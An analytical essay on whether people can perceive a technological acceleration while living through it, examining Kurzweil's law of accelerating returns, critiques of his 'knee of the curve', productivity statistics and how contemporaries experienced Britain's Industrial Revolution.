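# Would people notice a technological acceleration while living through it?

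## What would it mean to notice an acceleration?

A technological acceleration is a rise in the rate at which technology improves. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that progress keeps getting faster because technology builds on itself. He and others hold that this has become noticeable in ordinary life. Critics answer that their grandparents lived through bigger changes, that every generation has felt rushed, and that growth statistics show no acceleration.

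Much of this dispute comes from imprecise wording. Someone who says that "things are speeding up" may mean that there is a lot of new technology, that more of it arrives each year than the year before, or that its percentage growth is rising. Only the last is an acceleration in the strict sense. "Noticing" is equally ambiguous, since people can notice a good deal about technological change without noticing that its percentage growth is rising.

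### Level, growth rate and acceleration

Output per person, the value of what an economy produces in a year divided by its population, rises over long periods largely because people find better ways of making things. If it stands at $50,000, that is its level. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises in a year, and an acceleration is a rise in the growth rate, for instance from 1 percent a year to 2 percent. One measurement gives the level, and two give a growth rate. Detecting an acceleration takes at least three, because there has to be an earlier growth rate to compare with the later one.

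Growth by the same percentage every year is exponential. It is easiest to picture by its doubling time, the number of years the quantity takes to double, which is roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in percent. Here is how $50,000 grows, after inflation, at three steady rates.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 80 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 70 years | $50,500 | $55,200 | $111,000 |
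| 2% | 35 years | $51,000 | $60,900 | $244,000 |
| 10% | 7 years | $55,000 | $130,000 | $102 million |

On an income of $50,000, the difference between 1 percent and 2 percent growth is $500 after one year, or a little under $10 a week. A new job or a spell of illness would affect income far more. After ten years, the person in the 2 percent economy is about a fifth better off instead of a tenth, which is still hard to tell from ordinary luck. Over a lifetime, 1 percent growth makes the world about twice as rich, while 2 percent makes it nearly five times as rich. At 10 percent growth, output doubles in the time a child goes through primary school, and people would notice that without seeing the statistics.

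Suppose that annual growth in output per person rises from 1 percent to 2 percent when someone is forty. By the time they are fifty, output per person is about 10 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. But they cannot observe how things would have been if growth had stayed at 1 percent, and can only compare the present with their memory of earlier decades.

The rates that people argue about are this small. The usual statistical indicator of technical progress is labour productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook defines it as real output per hour worked, so an economy does not look more advanced merely because its people work longer. In the United States it has grown by 2.1 percent a year since 1947, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The rate was 1.5 percent between late 2007 and late 2019, and 2.1 percent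 from then until mid-2026. Growth has therefore accelerated relative to the previous business cycle, but not relative to the long-run average. The change shortens the doubling time from about 47 years to 33, which matters a great deal over generations but is hardly noticeable from one year to the next.

Labour productivity is also an imperfect measure of technology. A road crew that gets a second excavator of the same old model will dig more per hour, even though nothing new has been invented. The handbook lists better skills, better management and larger-scale production among the other possible causes of a rise. Another measure, total factor productivity, removes the contribution of extra machines and other measured inputs, but it still includes the effects of management and scale.

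Some people claim much more than a single step up from one steady rate to another. In superexponential growth the percentage rate itself keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the equation that economists commonly use for this, in which a quantity A grows at the speed

dA/dt = kAʳ

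where k is a constant and the exponent r settles the kind of growth. If r is 1, doubling A doubles its yearly gain, the percentage rate stays put, and growth is exponential. If r is more than 1, doubling A more than doubles its yearly gain. With r at 2, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the last: 40 years, then 20, then 10, and so on. Those periods add up to 80 years however many of them there are, so the curve heads for infinity at a fixed date. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects the infinity to arrive; they expect the model to stop fitting some time before. He also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without any such date. If the yearly gain is proportional to A multiplied by its own logarithm, the growth rate rises exponentially for ever, and this is the pattern that Kurzweil claims for technology under the name of "double" exponential growth.

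People have lived through an acceleration without being able to notice it. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the growth rate of the human population had risen over the last million years roughly in proportion to the population's size. For most of that time, the rate rose too slowly for anyone to see it change within a lifetime.

### Four things that noticing can mean

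The least demanding sense of noticing is seeing new things, such as a machine on the desk that was not there last year. A second is feeling that new things come faster than before, which also requires remembering how fast they used to come. A third is identifying the cause, which means telling faster technical progress apart from an economic boom, a war or a demanding new employer. A fourth is showing the acceleration with data, well enough to persuade a person who does not share the feeling. These need not come in that order. For example, an economist can find an acceleration in a table of figures even if nobody felt it.

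People can easily see new things without any acceleration, because a constant growth rate produces larger additions each year. At a steady 2 percent, an economy producing $50,000 per person adds $1,000 per person in its first year. Thirty-five years later, it has doubled and adds $2,000 per person a year, though the growth rate hasn't changed.

In *Economic Statistics, the New Economy, and the Productivity Slowdown* (1999), Jack Triplett of the Brookings Institution responded to fellow economists who thought official figures must be missing a revolution because they could see so many new products. He asked them to imagine an economy with 100 products that grows 10 percent a year, with all progress coming from new products. It needs 10 new products in the first year, 11 in the next and 12 the year after that to keep growing at the same rate. After ten years it needs 26 a year, and after twenty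 years more than 60. People living in this economy would see more new products every year even though growth had not accelerated.

His real example is the American grocery store. The average store carried 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. The range grew by about 280 products a year in the first period and about 450 a year in the second, but the percentage growth rate fell from 6.0 percent a year to 3.5. A shopper in 1994 who felt that the shelves were filling up faster than in her mother's day was right about the number of products added each year, but wrong if she thought the percentage growth rate had risen.

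The rate is the right thing to look at for productivity, as Triplett says, because a productivity figure is a percentage. It is less clearly right for human experience. People do not get extra hours in the day as the stock of products grows, so the number of new things to learn each year may well be what wears on them. If so, plain exponential growth would feel like a speeding up to every generation. Each generation would be reporting something true, but its report would not be evidence that growth had accelerated.

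The word "acceleration" can mislead readers, because some of the literature uses it for steady growth. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, in *What Is Social Acceleration?*, defines it as "an increase in quantity per unit of time". By that definition, an economy growing at a steady 2 percent is always accelerating.

Another weakness of counting is that it treats every new thing as equally important. Triplett borrows the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall's example of railways bringing fresh sea fish to inland England for the first time. Triplett says nobody knows whether the fish were a smaller addition to what people could buy, relative to how little they could buy before, than cheap Australian wine was for Americans a century later.

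Even people who feel an acceleration and think they know its cause may be unable to show that it is happening. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "what everyone feels to have been a technological revolution" had come with slower productivity growth everywhere. His next sentence was the famous remark about seeing the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to the official American figures that Triplett gives, total factor productivity grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 0.2 percent a year afterwards. Either the feeling or the figures were wrong. Triplett thought the slowdown was real, but granted that statisticians had no good way of measuring the output of banks, insurers and consultants, the sort of businesses that were buying many of the computers.

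Recent figures are no easier to interpret. American labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026), but it was only 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. On the same day, statisticians revised the previous quarter's growth from 1.4 percent to 2.1 percent. That revision is larger than the difference in growth between the last two business cycles. How many years of such data it takes to be sure of a change in trend is a separate statistical problem.

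### Technology, society and the pace of life

People who say that life is speeding up often mean something other than technology. Rosa distinguishes three things: technical acceleration, meaning faster transport, communication and production; faster social change, as when people switch jobs, partners or political parties more often; and the pace of life, meaning how much a person does or experiences in a day and how short of time they feel. He complains that almost every study of the subject focuses on one of these and wrongly treats evidence about the others as evidence of it.

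One of his examples is a set of figures that is popular in talks about technology. Radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television took 13 years to reach as many viewers, and the internet reached 50 million connections in barely 4. The anthropologist Thomas Hylland Eriksen asked whether, after that, anyone could still doubt that change had accelerated. Rosa thinks that they could. The figures describe how quickly people take up an invention, which is a fact about society, and they do not establish how quickly technology itself improves. (A fixed target of 50 million is also easier to hit when there are more people, and more of them can afford the thing.)

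Hurry is even weaker evidence, because faster technology should by itself give people more free time. If a journey takes half as long and people travel no further than before, they gain time. They run short only when they add activities faster than the machines save time. For example, if speed doubles but people travel three times as far, they spend 50% more time on the road. Rosa cites an American time-use study from 1975 in which vacuum cleaners saved their owners one minute a day, and dishwashers and washing machines saved no time. People fill the time because of ambitions and social expectations, so someone may be right that they are more rushed than ten years ago without having learned anything about the rate of invention.

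Technology and society can also change at different speeds, or at different times. *Are we living in a time of particularly rapid social change?* (Kavanagh, Lightfoot and Lilley, 2021) quotes the management writer Peter Drucker, who thought in 1969 that the world of hippies and moon rockets was very different from the Victorians' world, but that its industries and their technology were still largely inherited from the Victorians. His view of the technology is debatable, since jet airliners and transistors existed by 1969. But the combination he describes is possible, and a person living through it would have felt a great upheaval that no technical acceleration had caused.

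Kavanagh and his colleagues also cite the sociologist William Ogburn, who in 1922 coined the term "cultural lag" for the delay before law, custom and family life adjust to a new invention. If the lag is long, the years that feel most turbulent may come well after the years of fastest invention. There is also no overall measure of social change that could settle the matter because, as they point out, measures such as the divorce rate and life expectancy can't be added together.

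### Two ways to be wrong

People can misjudge the pace of technology by failing to notice an acceleration or by perceiving one that did not occur.

The first is easy to imagine after the table above. A rise from 1 percent to 2 adds a few dollars a week at the start, and people get used to things. Kurzweil says that people naturally adapt to a changing pace, and that a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. This creates some tension in his position, because the more easily people adapt, the less their failure to notice an acceleration is evidence against one, but the less reason there is to expect them to feel one.

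The opposite error, perceiving an acceleration that isn't happening, has more sources. People can mistake steady growth for acceleration because it brings more new things every year. They can also be misled by social upheaval, busy days, or one conspicuous product in an otherwise slow decade. Some may be right by accident, when technology has accelerated but they are reacting to changes in their own lives, such as a new baby or a longer commute. A survey of people's impressions therefore proves little in either direction unless we also know what they were responding to.

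Checking people's impressions against official statistics is not enough to find the errors, because the statistics can also miss an acceleration or show a false one, as the argument over Solow's remark shows. The evidence has to come from several sources: claims by Kurzweil and others about what people could feel, accounts from people who lived through earlier accelerations, measured rates of growth and invention, surveys that repeat one question over decades, experiments on how people judge growth, the statistics of detecting a change in trend, and progress in artificial intelligence up to late 2026.

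## What did Kurzweil say people could already feel?

Kurzweil expanded the 2001 essay into a much longer book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Both are mainly about the future, especially the "singularity", a coming period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. But Kurzweil also claimed that technological change had been speeding up for as long as technology had existed, that earlier people could not see this, and that people around 2000 were just beginning to see it.

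### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns starts with people using one generation of tools to build the next. Engineers design new chips on computers that contain the old ones, so as tools get better, they also improve faster. Kurzweil adds that as a technology becomes better value, people spend more on developing it, which speeds up its progress again. Progress with any single method, such as packing more transistors onto a flat chip, follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then level as the method reaches its limit. Kurzweil expects a new method to take over at that point, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth.

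For computing, he puts this into equations. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to V. Together these give

dW/dt = cW

where c is a constant. This is ordinary exponential growth, the case r = 1 of the equation that Ord sets out. Kurzweil then lets spending on computing, N, grow exponentially as well, which gives dW/dt = cNW. The percentage growth rate of W is now cN, which rises exponentially, and this gives his "double" exponential growth. (The solution printed in the essay contains a slip, since its growth rate rises only in a straight line, but the equation does yield what he claims.)

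His evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. That acceleration did not continue, according to his own later figures. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he gives a doubling time of about sixteen months and calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Doubling every year for those eighteen years would have made it about 260,000 times as much. The two books may not use quite the same set of machines, but growth that was still accelerating should have produced the larger number.

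Kurzweil made a simpler claim about technology as a whole, that its rate of progress doubles every decade. "Rate" here means the amount of progress made in a year. If that amount doubles every ten years, the accumulated total does too, which is steady growth of about 7 percent a year. The headline version of the law therefore describes exponential growth without acceleration in the strict sense. Kurzweil adds in brackets in the essay that the acceleration is itself growing exponentially, but he gives no figure, so only the ten-year doubling can be tested.

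### Rice, lilies and the early internet

Kurzweil says that exponential trends already existed a thousand years ago but were so flat that they looked like no trend at all. People expected the future to be like the present, and for them it was. He uses two stories and a real case to explain how a trend can go unnoticed for so long.

In the essay's story, the inventor of chess asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, with the number doubling on each square after that. The emperor hands over spoonfuls, then bowls, then barrels. Halfway through the board, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field, and the emperor starts to notice. The whole board would take 18 million trillion grains. Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings of computer performance since the Second World War, so he placed his readers of 2001 in the middle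 of the board.

The book instead describes a lake owner who stays at home to keep lily pads from covering the water, because they double in number every few days. For months he sees only small patches. He leaves on holiday when less than 1 percent of the lake is covered, and returns a few weeks later to find that the pads have covered it all and the fish are dead. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, enough to go from under 1 percent of the lake to all of it.

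The internet is a real example. During the 1980s it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes, or connected computers, in two years, and the general public didn't notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same amount of time, and everybody noticed. The growth rate was the same, but the first quadrupling added 60,000 computers and the second added 60 million.

In all three examples, something outside the curve makes the growth visible: the emperor's granary, the size of the lake, or the number of people who might go online. People who discovered the internet in 1996 noticed how large it had become, not a change in its growth rate, which had stayed the same. Growth also ends once the pads cover the lake. A single technology can therefore be conspicuous only for its last few doublings, a more modest conclusion than Kurzweil's.

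Kurzweil used the term "knee of the curve" for the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive. In 2005 he wrote that both the capacity of information technology and the rate at which people adopt fundamentally new methods were beginning to reach this stage.

### People adapt to the pace

Kurzweil thinks the trend is becoming noticeable, but he spends much of the chapter complaining that people have not noticed it. He says almost everyone he meets holds the "intuitive linear view", the assumption that change will continue at its recent pace. He attributes this partly to the fact that any short piece of the curve looks nearly straight. He also blames memory, which is dominated by recent experience, so even people old enough to have watched the pace increase have the impression that it is constant.

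Kurzweil has some good examples of experts underestimating progress. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many of them doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years, but the project was completed slightly ahead of schedule. However, Kurzweil can be too optimistic when he corrects other people's forecasts. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they like without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that they would be available in five to ten. No such drug was on sale by 2013.

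Elsewhere in the same book he treats the acceleration as common knowledge. He writes that people readily agree it is happening when somebody states it simply, and that his charts of it match "our commonsense observations". In one of his imaginary dialogues, a woman named Molly, living in 2004, has trouble keeping up with everything flying at her. Yet he also says that it took him forty years to see what was right in front of him.

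The two positions are less contradictory than they look. Someone in 1998 could be astonished by the World Wide Web and still assume that the next ten years would bring roughly as much change as the last ten. She would have noticed the new technology but not the acceleration. If so, Kurzweil can't use people's ready agreement that change is speeding up as evidence that they perceived it, because their sense of pace keeps resetting. That leaves him with the arithmetic, which doesn't depend on intuition.

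### What a doubling every decade implies

A "year of progress" here means the amount of technological progress made in 2000. If the pace doubles every ten years, it is 2^(t/10) times as high t years after 2000. The total progress since 2000 is the area under that curve, (10/ln 2) × (2^(t/10) − 1).

| Year | Pace compared with 2000 | Total progress since 2000, in years at the 2000 pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
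| 2010 | 2 times | 14 |
| 2020 | 4 times | 43 |
| 2026 | 6 times | 73 |
| 2050 | 32 times | 447 |
| 2100 | 1,024 times | 14,800 |

Kurzweil says the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress, where a smooth curve gives 14,800. Crediting every decade with the pace reached at its end produces his number, since 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) is 20,460. The same shortcut reproduces two of his other round numbers. It makes the twentieth century worth 20 years of progress at the 2000 pace, where the smooth curve gives 14, and it fits the next hundred years of progress into 25 calendar years, where the smooth curve needs 30. The difference matters little, because both methods make the twenty-first century about a thousand times as productive as the twentieth.

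We can now check the prediction in the row for 2026. This year should bring about six times as much technological change as 2000 did. The years since 2000 should also have brought five times as much change as the entire twentieth century, which began without aeroplanes, antibiotics or radio broadcasting. A person who is fifty in 2026 was twenty-four in 2000 and remembers it well. People could easily miss a rise in growth from 1 percent to 2, but they would have to adapt very thoroughly to miss a sixfold increase in the pace of change.

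The prediction gives no unit for measuring progress. Computing per dollar fits it easily, but American labour productivity does not, since it has plainly not been growing at six times its rate in 2000. Even where the inputs to a technology do grow exponentially, the results that people care about may not. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plots the playing strength of chess computers from the 1980s onwards. Computing power and the quality of chess algorithms both grew exponentially, but the machines' Elo rating, the standard measure of chess skill, rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years. A lead of 100 points on that scale means winning 64 percent of the time, whoever is playing. Someone who played against these machines throughout that period would have seen them improve steadily rather than explosively.

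Without an agreed unit, a forecaster can also choose a convenient interpretation afterwards. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie discussed Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that computers would disappear by 2010. If that meant computing would move into phones and tablets, it was true, but such devices were already on sale when he said it. Kurzweil scored his own 108 predictions for 2009 and judged 89 entirely correct. A claim that change comes six times as fast is at least as open to interpretation as those predictions, unless someone fixes the measure in advance.

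In *Appendix L* to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess argues that Kurzweil's numbers are self-refuting. Kurzweil said that the next 20 years' worth of progress would take 14 years and the 20 after that only 7. Bess keeps halving the time. After 15 steps, about 27 years on, all the technological change of the twentieth century fits into roughly eight hours, which he finds palpably absurd.

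But a pace that doubles every decade does not lead there. On the smooth curve, successive blocks of 20 years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The first two are close to fourteen and seven, which Bess understandably read as the start of a halving sequence. But the pace needs ten years to double, so once a block takes less than that, the next one cannot be half as long. The pace would reach Bess's century of progress in eight hours around 2145. His sequence is superexponential, and its pace reaches infinity after 28 years, since 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on add up to 28.

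Kurzweil would not accept the label "absurd". He describes future scientists who are a million times more intelligent and a million times faster than today's, and who make a century of progress in an hour. Bess's stronger objection is that real exponential processes stop. A nuclear chain reaction doubles until it has used up its fuel or blown it apart. Kurzweil answers with the chain of S-curves, which works as long as somebody keeps finding the next method.

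### Does the curve have a knee?

An exponential curve has no knee. The blogger amitp (2005), in *singularity is near*, made this objection when he was ten pages into the book, and wondered why nobody else was making it. The proof takes one line. Moving s years along a curve that doubles every decade gives

2^((t+s)/10) = 2^(s/10) × 2^(t/10)

so all that happens is that every height gets multiplied by the same number. Anyone who draws the curve picks a vertical scale that fits the highest point, and on that scale the multiplication disappears. A graph of the century up to 1900 and a graph of the century up to 2026 are the same picture. Each stands at half its final height ten years before the right-hand edge, a quarter twenty years before and an eighth thirty years before. The eye finds a bend somewhere in that stretch. The investor Steve Jurvetson, whom amitp quotes, noted that if one waits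 five years and plots again, the apparent knee will have moved forward five years.

One of the blog's readers objected to amitp calling such curves "scale-free". An exponential has a natural scale, its doubling time, but no special date.

Another reader offered probably the best defence of Kurzweil. He suggested that the knee is the point at which a technology begins to affect the daily life of most people in rich countries. For the internet, that was some time between the first magazine covers about the "information superhighway" and 2000. This definition makes sense of the rice and the lilies, and it gives a real date for a single technology, but not for technology as a whole. Some invention has crossed that threshold in every decade since the railways, so every generation could report that it had just reached the knee.

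In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis defines the knee as roughly the point where an S-curve starts to fall below the exponential it has been following. By this definition, the knee comes before a slowdown, and the remaining growth is only about ten times what has already happened.

Another way to defend the idea is to note that the pace of change can't always have doubled every ten years. If it had done so since the year 1000, it would have doubled a hundred times by 2000, and medieval technology would have advanced a million trillion trillion times more slowly than ours. Kurzweil himself says that a fundamental change of method took a century or two around the year 1000 and takes a few years now, a difference of about fiftyfold. The doubling time must therefore once have been much longer, which makes progress over the long history he describes superexponential.

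A superexponential curve can have a special period, because its doubling time shrinks and eventually becomes shorter than a human life. Someone who lives to eighty sees the pace rise by 12 percent if it doubles every 500 years, but 256-fold if it doubles every ten. That shift could reasonably be called a knee, but on Kurzweil's account it would have come long before 2005. He says the first twenty years of the twentieth century brought more advancement than the whole of the nineteenth, so the average pace had risen more than fivefold. If so, a seventy-year-old in 1920 had already lived through a change of pace about as large as the one Kurzweil predicts for 2000 to 2026.

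### Milestones and memory

For the longer history, Kurzweil relies on charts of milestones. The best known, "Countdown to Singularity", plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, using logarithmic scales for both. Life, complex cells, mammals, stone tools, agriculture, printing and the personal computer fall roughly along a straight line, and the gaps shrink from two billion years to the 14 years between the personal computer and the Web.

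Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, criticized this chart in 2006 in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium. The journalist Kevin Drum had extended the chart's line to the present day, which implied that the singularity was already happening. Kelly argued that such a chart always gives this result, because the gaps shrink to nothing at its right-hand edge, which is always the present. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, it would have shown the singularity arriving in 1800. Kelly reposted the essay in 2026, with a note saying that people still believed they were living through a singularity and that he still thought it was an illusion.

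Kelly is right about exponential curves, for the reason that amitp gave. But a straight line on this chart represents a different kind of curve, in which the gaps between milestones shrink in proportion to their distance from a particular date. That date is the same whenever the observer lives. Suppose the gaps have been 320, 160, 80, 40 and 20 years. They converge on a point 20 years after the last milestone, and somebody who knew only the first two gaps could have calculated the same point. Given our list of events up to 1800, Franklin would have put the singularity somewhere near our own time. To put it in 1800, he would have needed a list crowded with events of the 1780s and 1790s that we no longer think important.

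In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suspected that people do make such lists. He first drew up one in which the gaps between turning points in 40,000 years of history halve repeatedly, so that the turning points converge on 2040. Then he told readers to be skeptical of it. He was born in 1963 and would like to see the convergence himself, so he had a motive to place it around that date. He suggested that a historian in 1525 might have taken the printing press (around 1444), Columbus (48 years later) and the Reformation (another 24 years later), and predicted that history would converge around 1540.

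Schmidhuber's explanation is that individuals and societies may give equal space in memory to the periods two to four, four to eight, and eight to sixteen lifetimes ago. If each period has room for one milestone, the gaps between remembered milestones will halve towards the present, even if equally important things have been happening at a constant rate. Similarly, the critic Piero Scaruffi argues in *Intelligence is not Artificial* (2018) that our age seems fast because we know the present much better than the past.

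Kurzweil anticipated part of this objection. He says that the line does not depend on his choice of events, and shows it again with fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. This answers the suspicion that he picked convenient events, but not Schmidhuber's point that Kurzweil's historians are all our contemporaries. Combining the lists averages out the compilers' individual quirks, but not a bias they all share. A natural check would be to see whether the events listed in encyclopaedias from 1800 and 1900 cluster towards their own publication dates.

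Kurzweil had a stronger reply for computing. In The Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points that fit his curves. Lanier said a pessimist could start with Sputnik, continue with Apollo and the space shuttle, end with the recent failures of Mars missions, and "prove" that space exploration was winding down. Kurzweil answered that the trends became clearer as he added more machines to his graphs, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device of 1901 offered better value than those of 2001. This reply holds even against the memory objection, because calculations per second, unlike milestones, are the same unit in every century.

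Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil used, recalls in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) being told that he should have counted Facebook because it was just as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have thought so, or whether people a thousand years from now will. He grants that fading memory could by itself produce the exponential pattern. But he argues that the very greatest events do not fade, and that his results depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for us to have forgotten anything of that rank. His claim that the greatest events do not fade is reasonable for fire and writing. But his newest milestone is the arrival of AI in 2023, which he ranked alongside the printing press only two years after it happened, and the objection is that recent events can seem more important than they are because we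 remember them better.

Modis also draws the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil's. He fits a bell-shaped curve to 14 milestones since the taming of fire and finds that the pace of change is peaking now. He expects the next comparable milestone around 2050 and the one after it between 2085 and 2092. People can't yet tell the two forecasts apart by feel, because under both, they are living through the fastest change so far.

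### The steep part, twenty years later

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil writes that trends which were barely noticeable at the start of the century now affect billions of lives, and that the curve began to steepen sharply in the early 2020s. A review in The New Republic, *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, quotes him as saying that we are "finally getting to the steep part". In 2005 he defined the knee of the curve as the point where a trend becomes noticeable, and said we were beginning to reach it. The two statements are consistent if "beginning" can cover nearly twenty years, but they also fit Jurvetson's prediction that the knee would stay just behind whoever was drawing the graph.

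Kurzweil's examples in 2024 are better than his curve. Social media and smartphones went from almost no use to all-day use by most of the world's people, and the cost of reading a person's genome fell by about 99.997 percent. The first example is the kind of visible threshold that amitp's reader had in mind. Kurzweil also now limits the law to information technologies, which he says get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. This narrower law is easier to defend, but it no longer implies anything definite about how much change a person should encounter in a year.

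Kelly's essay gives a different reason for doubting that people would notice, which is that really deep transitions are invisible to those inside them. He imagines a caveman who tries to tell his friends that they have started using language, and one of them asks whether he has finished with that bone. When Kelly reposted the essay, a reader objected that the rules by which people coordinate can change abruptly even while the underlying trend stays smooth. Kelly agreed and said that such a shift could come any day. So even if the curve has no knee, the way people live could change suddenly.

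Kurzweil still thinks the public is missing most of what is going on, but in 2024 he attributed this to news coverage rather than to straight-line thinking. Daniel S. Smith, writing in *The Times of Israel*, quotes him as saying that disasters make for videos that people share, while "gradual progress doesn't generate dramatic footage". This explains why people may fail to see that life is getting better, the subject of the book's fourth chapter, but not necessarily why they would fail to see that change is getting faster. Someone who thinks the world is getting worse may well think it is doing so at increasing speed. The explanation also fits poorly with the sixfold prediction, because as progress speeds up, less of it should be too gradual to film.

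## Did people living through earlier accelerations notice them?

Britain's Industrial Revolution, the best-studied acceleration in economic history, was much gentler than its name suggests. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted trends to annual estimates of output per person going back to 1270. Their trend rises by 0.27 percent a year between 1707 and 1822, and by 1.03 percent a year after that. They chose the break dates by eye, starting from other historians' account of the period, and found that nearby dates fitted less well. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, divides the period differently and finds a more gradual rise, from 0.44 percent a year between the 1750s and the 1800s to 0.74 percent between the 1800s and the 1850s.

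On these figures, output per person rose by 30 to 45 percent over the life of someone who was born in 1760 and died at seventy. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates that English productivity growth rose from 2 percent a decade before 1800 to 5 percent a decade between 1810 and 1860. But a fast-growing population kept real wages stagnant in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, so a mill hand could not have noticed the Industrial Revolution from her wages.

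The historian E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), calls the Industrial Revolution "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries". He says an ordinary person in the 1790s knew that France was having a revolution but would have been astonished to hear that they were living through one too. This is a fair description of living standards but less fair about the machines, which plenty of people noticed.

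### The economists who expected growth to end

Wrigley relies mainly on Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the founders of classical economics. All three expected growth to end in a stationary state, in which output stops rising. Production needed labour, capital and land, and the supply of land was fixed. A bigger population needed more food, more cloth needed more pasture for sheep, and more iron needed more wood for charcoal, so every industry competed for the same land. Farmers would have to use worse land or work the old land harder, and each extra worker and each extra pound invested would bring in less. Wages and profits would fall until growth stopped, which Ricardo blamed on "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land".

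This reasoning was sound for an economy that got its heat from wood and its motion from muscle, but coal removed the limit. In an article for the economics site VoxEU, Wrigley estimates that coal supplied half of England's energy by the early eighteenth century and well over 90 percent by the mid-nineteenth. The economists had no sudden jump to see, because coal consumption per head doubled about every fifty years from the 1560s to the 1850s. Like the internet in Kurzweil's example, coal use grew steadily until it was too big to overlook.

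The three economists were wrong about the future more than about the present, so I think it is unfair to cite them as proof that even the cleverest observers missed the Industrial Revolution. Hardy (2016), in *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution*, counts Smith among the writers who recognised that manufacturing had been expanding for a long time. Growth was slow while the three economists were writing, and Ricardo died in 1823, only a year after Crafts and Mills's break.

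Britain had also had an earlier burst of growth that faded. On Broadberry's figures, output per person grew by 0.82 percent a year in the second half of the seventeenth century, while population fell slightly. That was faster than in the first half of the nineteenth century, but growth then dropped to 0.19 percent. The later acceleration was a revolution because it did not fade, which nobody could have observed in 1817.

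### Cotton, canals and steam

Other people at the time did say something extraordinary was happening. Hardy quotes the journalist William Combe, who wrote in 1789 that Richard Arkwright's spinning machine "portended a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain". One water wheel could now spin more than 4,000 threads at once. Patrick Colquhoun, who had studied the cotton trade since the 1780s, wrote in 1814 that the speed of progress in manufacturing "exceeds all credibility". Ten years later William Huskisson, the minister in charge of trade, told Parliament he knew of nothing in the history of commerce comparable to the rise of cotton exports.

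These remarks look like accurate perceptions of an acceleration, but people had been saying similar things for decades. *Britain's Political, Cultural & Industrial Revolutions* (Corfield, 2014) documents this with eighteenth-century uses of the word "revolution" and similar phrases. The table compares some of these remarks with the growth in British output per hour given in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019).

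| Years | Growth in output per hour, per year | What somebody wrote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1700–1760 | 0.25% | 1754: England is as unlike the England of thirty years ago as it is unlike Borneo or Madagascar |
| 1760–1780 | −0.01% | 1767: "never was a more astonishing Revolution" than in roads and canals |
| 1780–1800 | 0.46% | 1789: Combe on Arkwright's machine |
| 1800–1830 | 0.29% | 1814: Colquhoun on the speed of manufacturing progress |
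| 1830–1856 | 1.11% | 1845: Friedrich Engels on the "industrial revolution" |

How astonished people were did not match how fast productivity was growing. The writer of 1767 was as impressed as Colquhoun, even though productivity was not growing at the time. Crafts warns that estimates of hours worked in this period are not very reliable, but the alternative series he mentions would mean that productivity fell between 1760 and 1800, which would make the mismatch larger.

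The writer of 1754 imagined people repeating a tour of England they had made thirty years earlier. In 1822 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, similarly told Parliament that someone who had been abroad since 1792 "would find the whole face of the country entirely altered". On Broadberry's figures, output per person rose by about 6 percent over the first thirty-year period and by 14 to 25 percent over the second. Both men may well have been right about what a traveller would see, since new roads, canals and mills are easy to see. But neither compared his thirty years with the thirty before, so neither was strictly reporting an acceleration.

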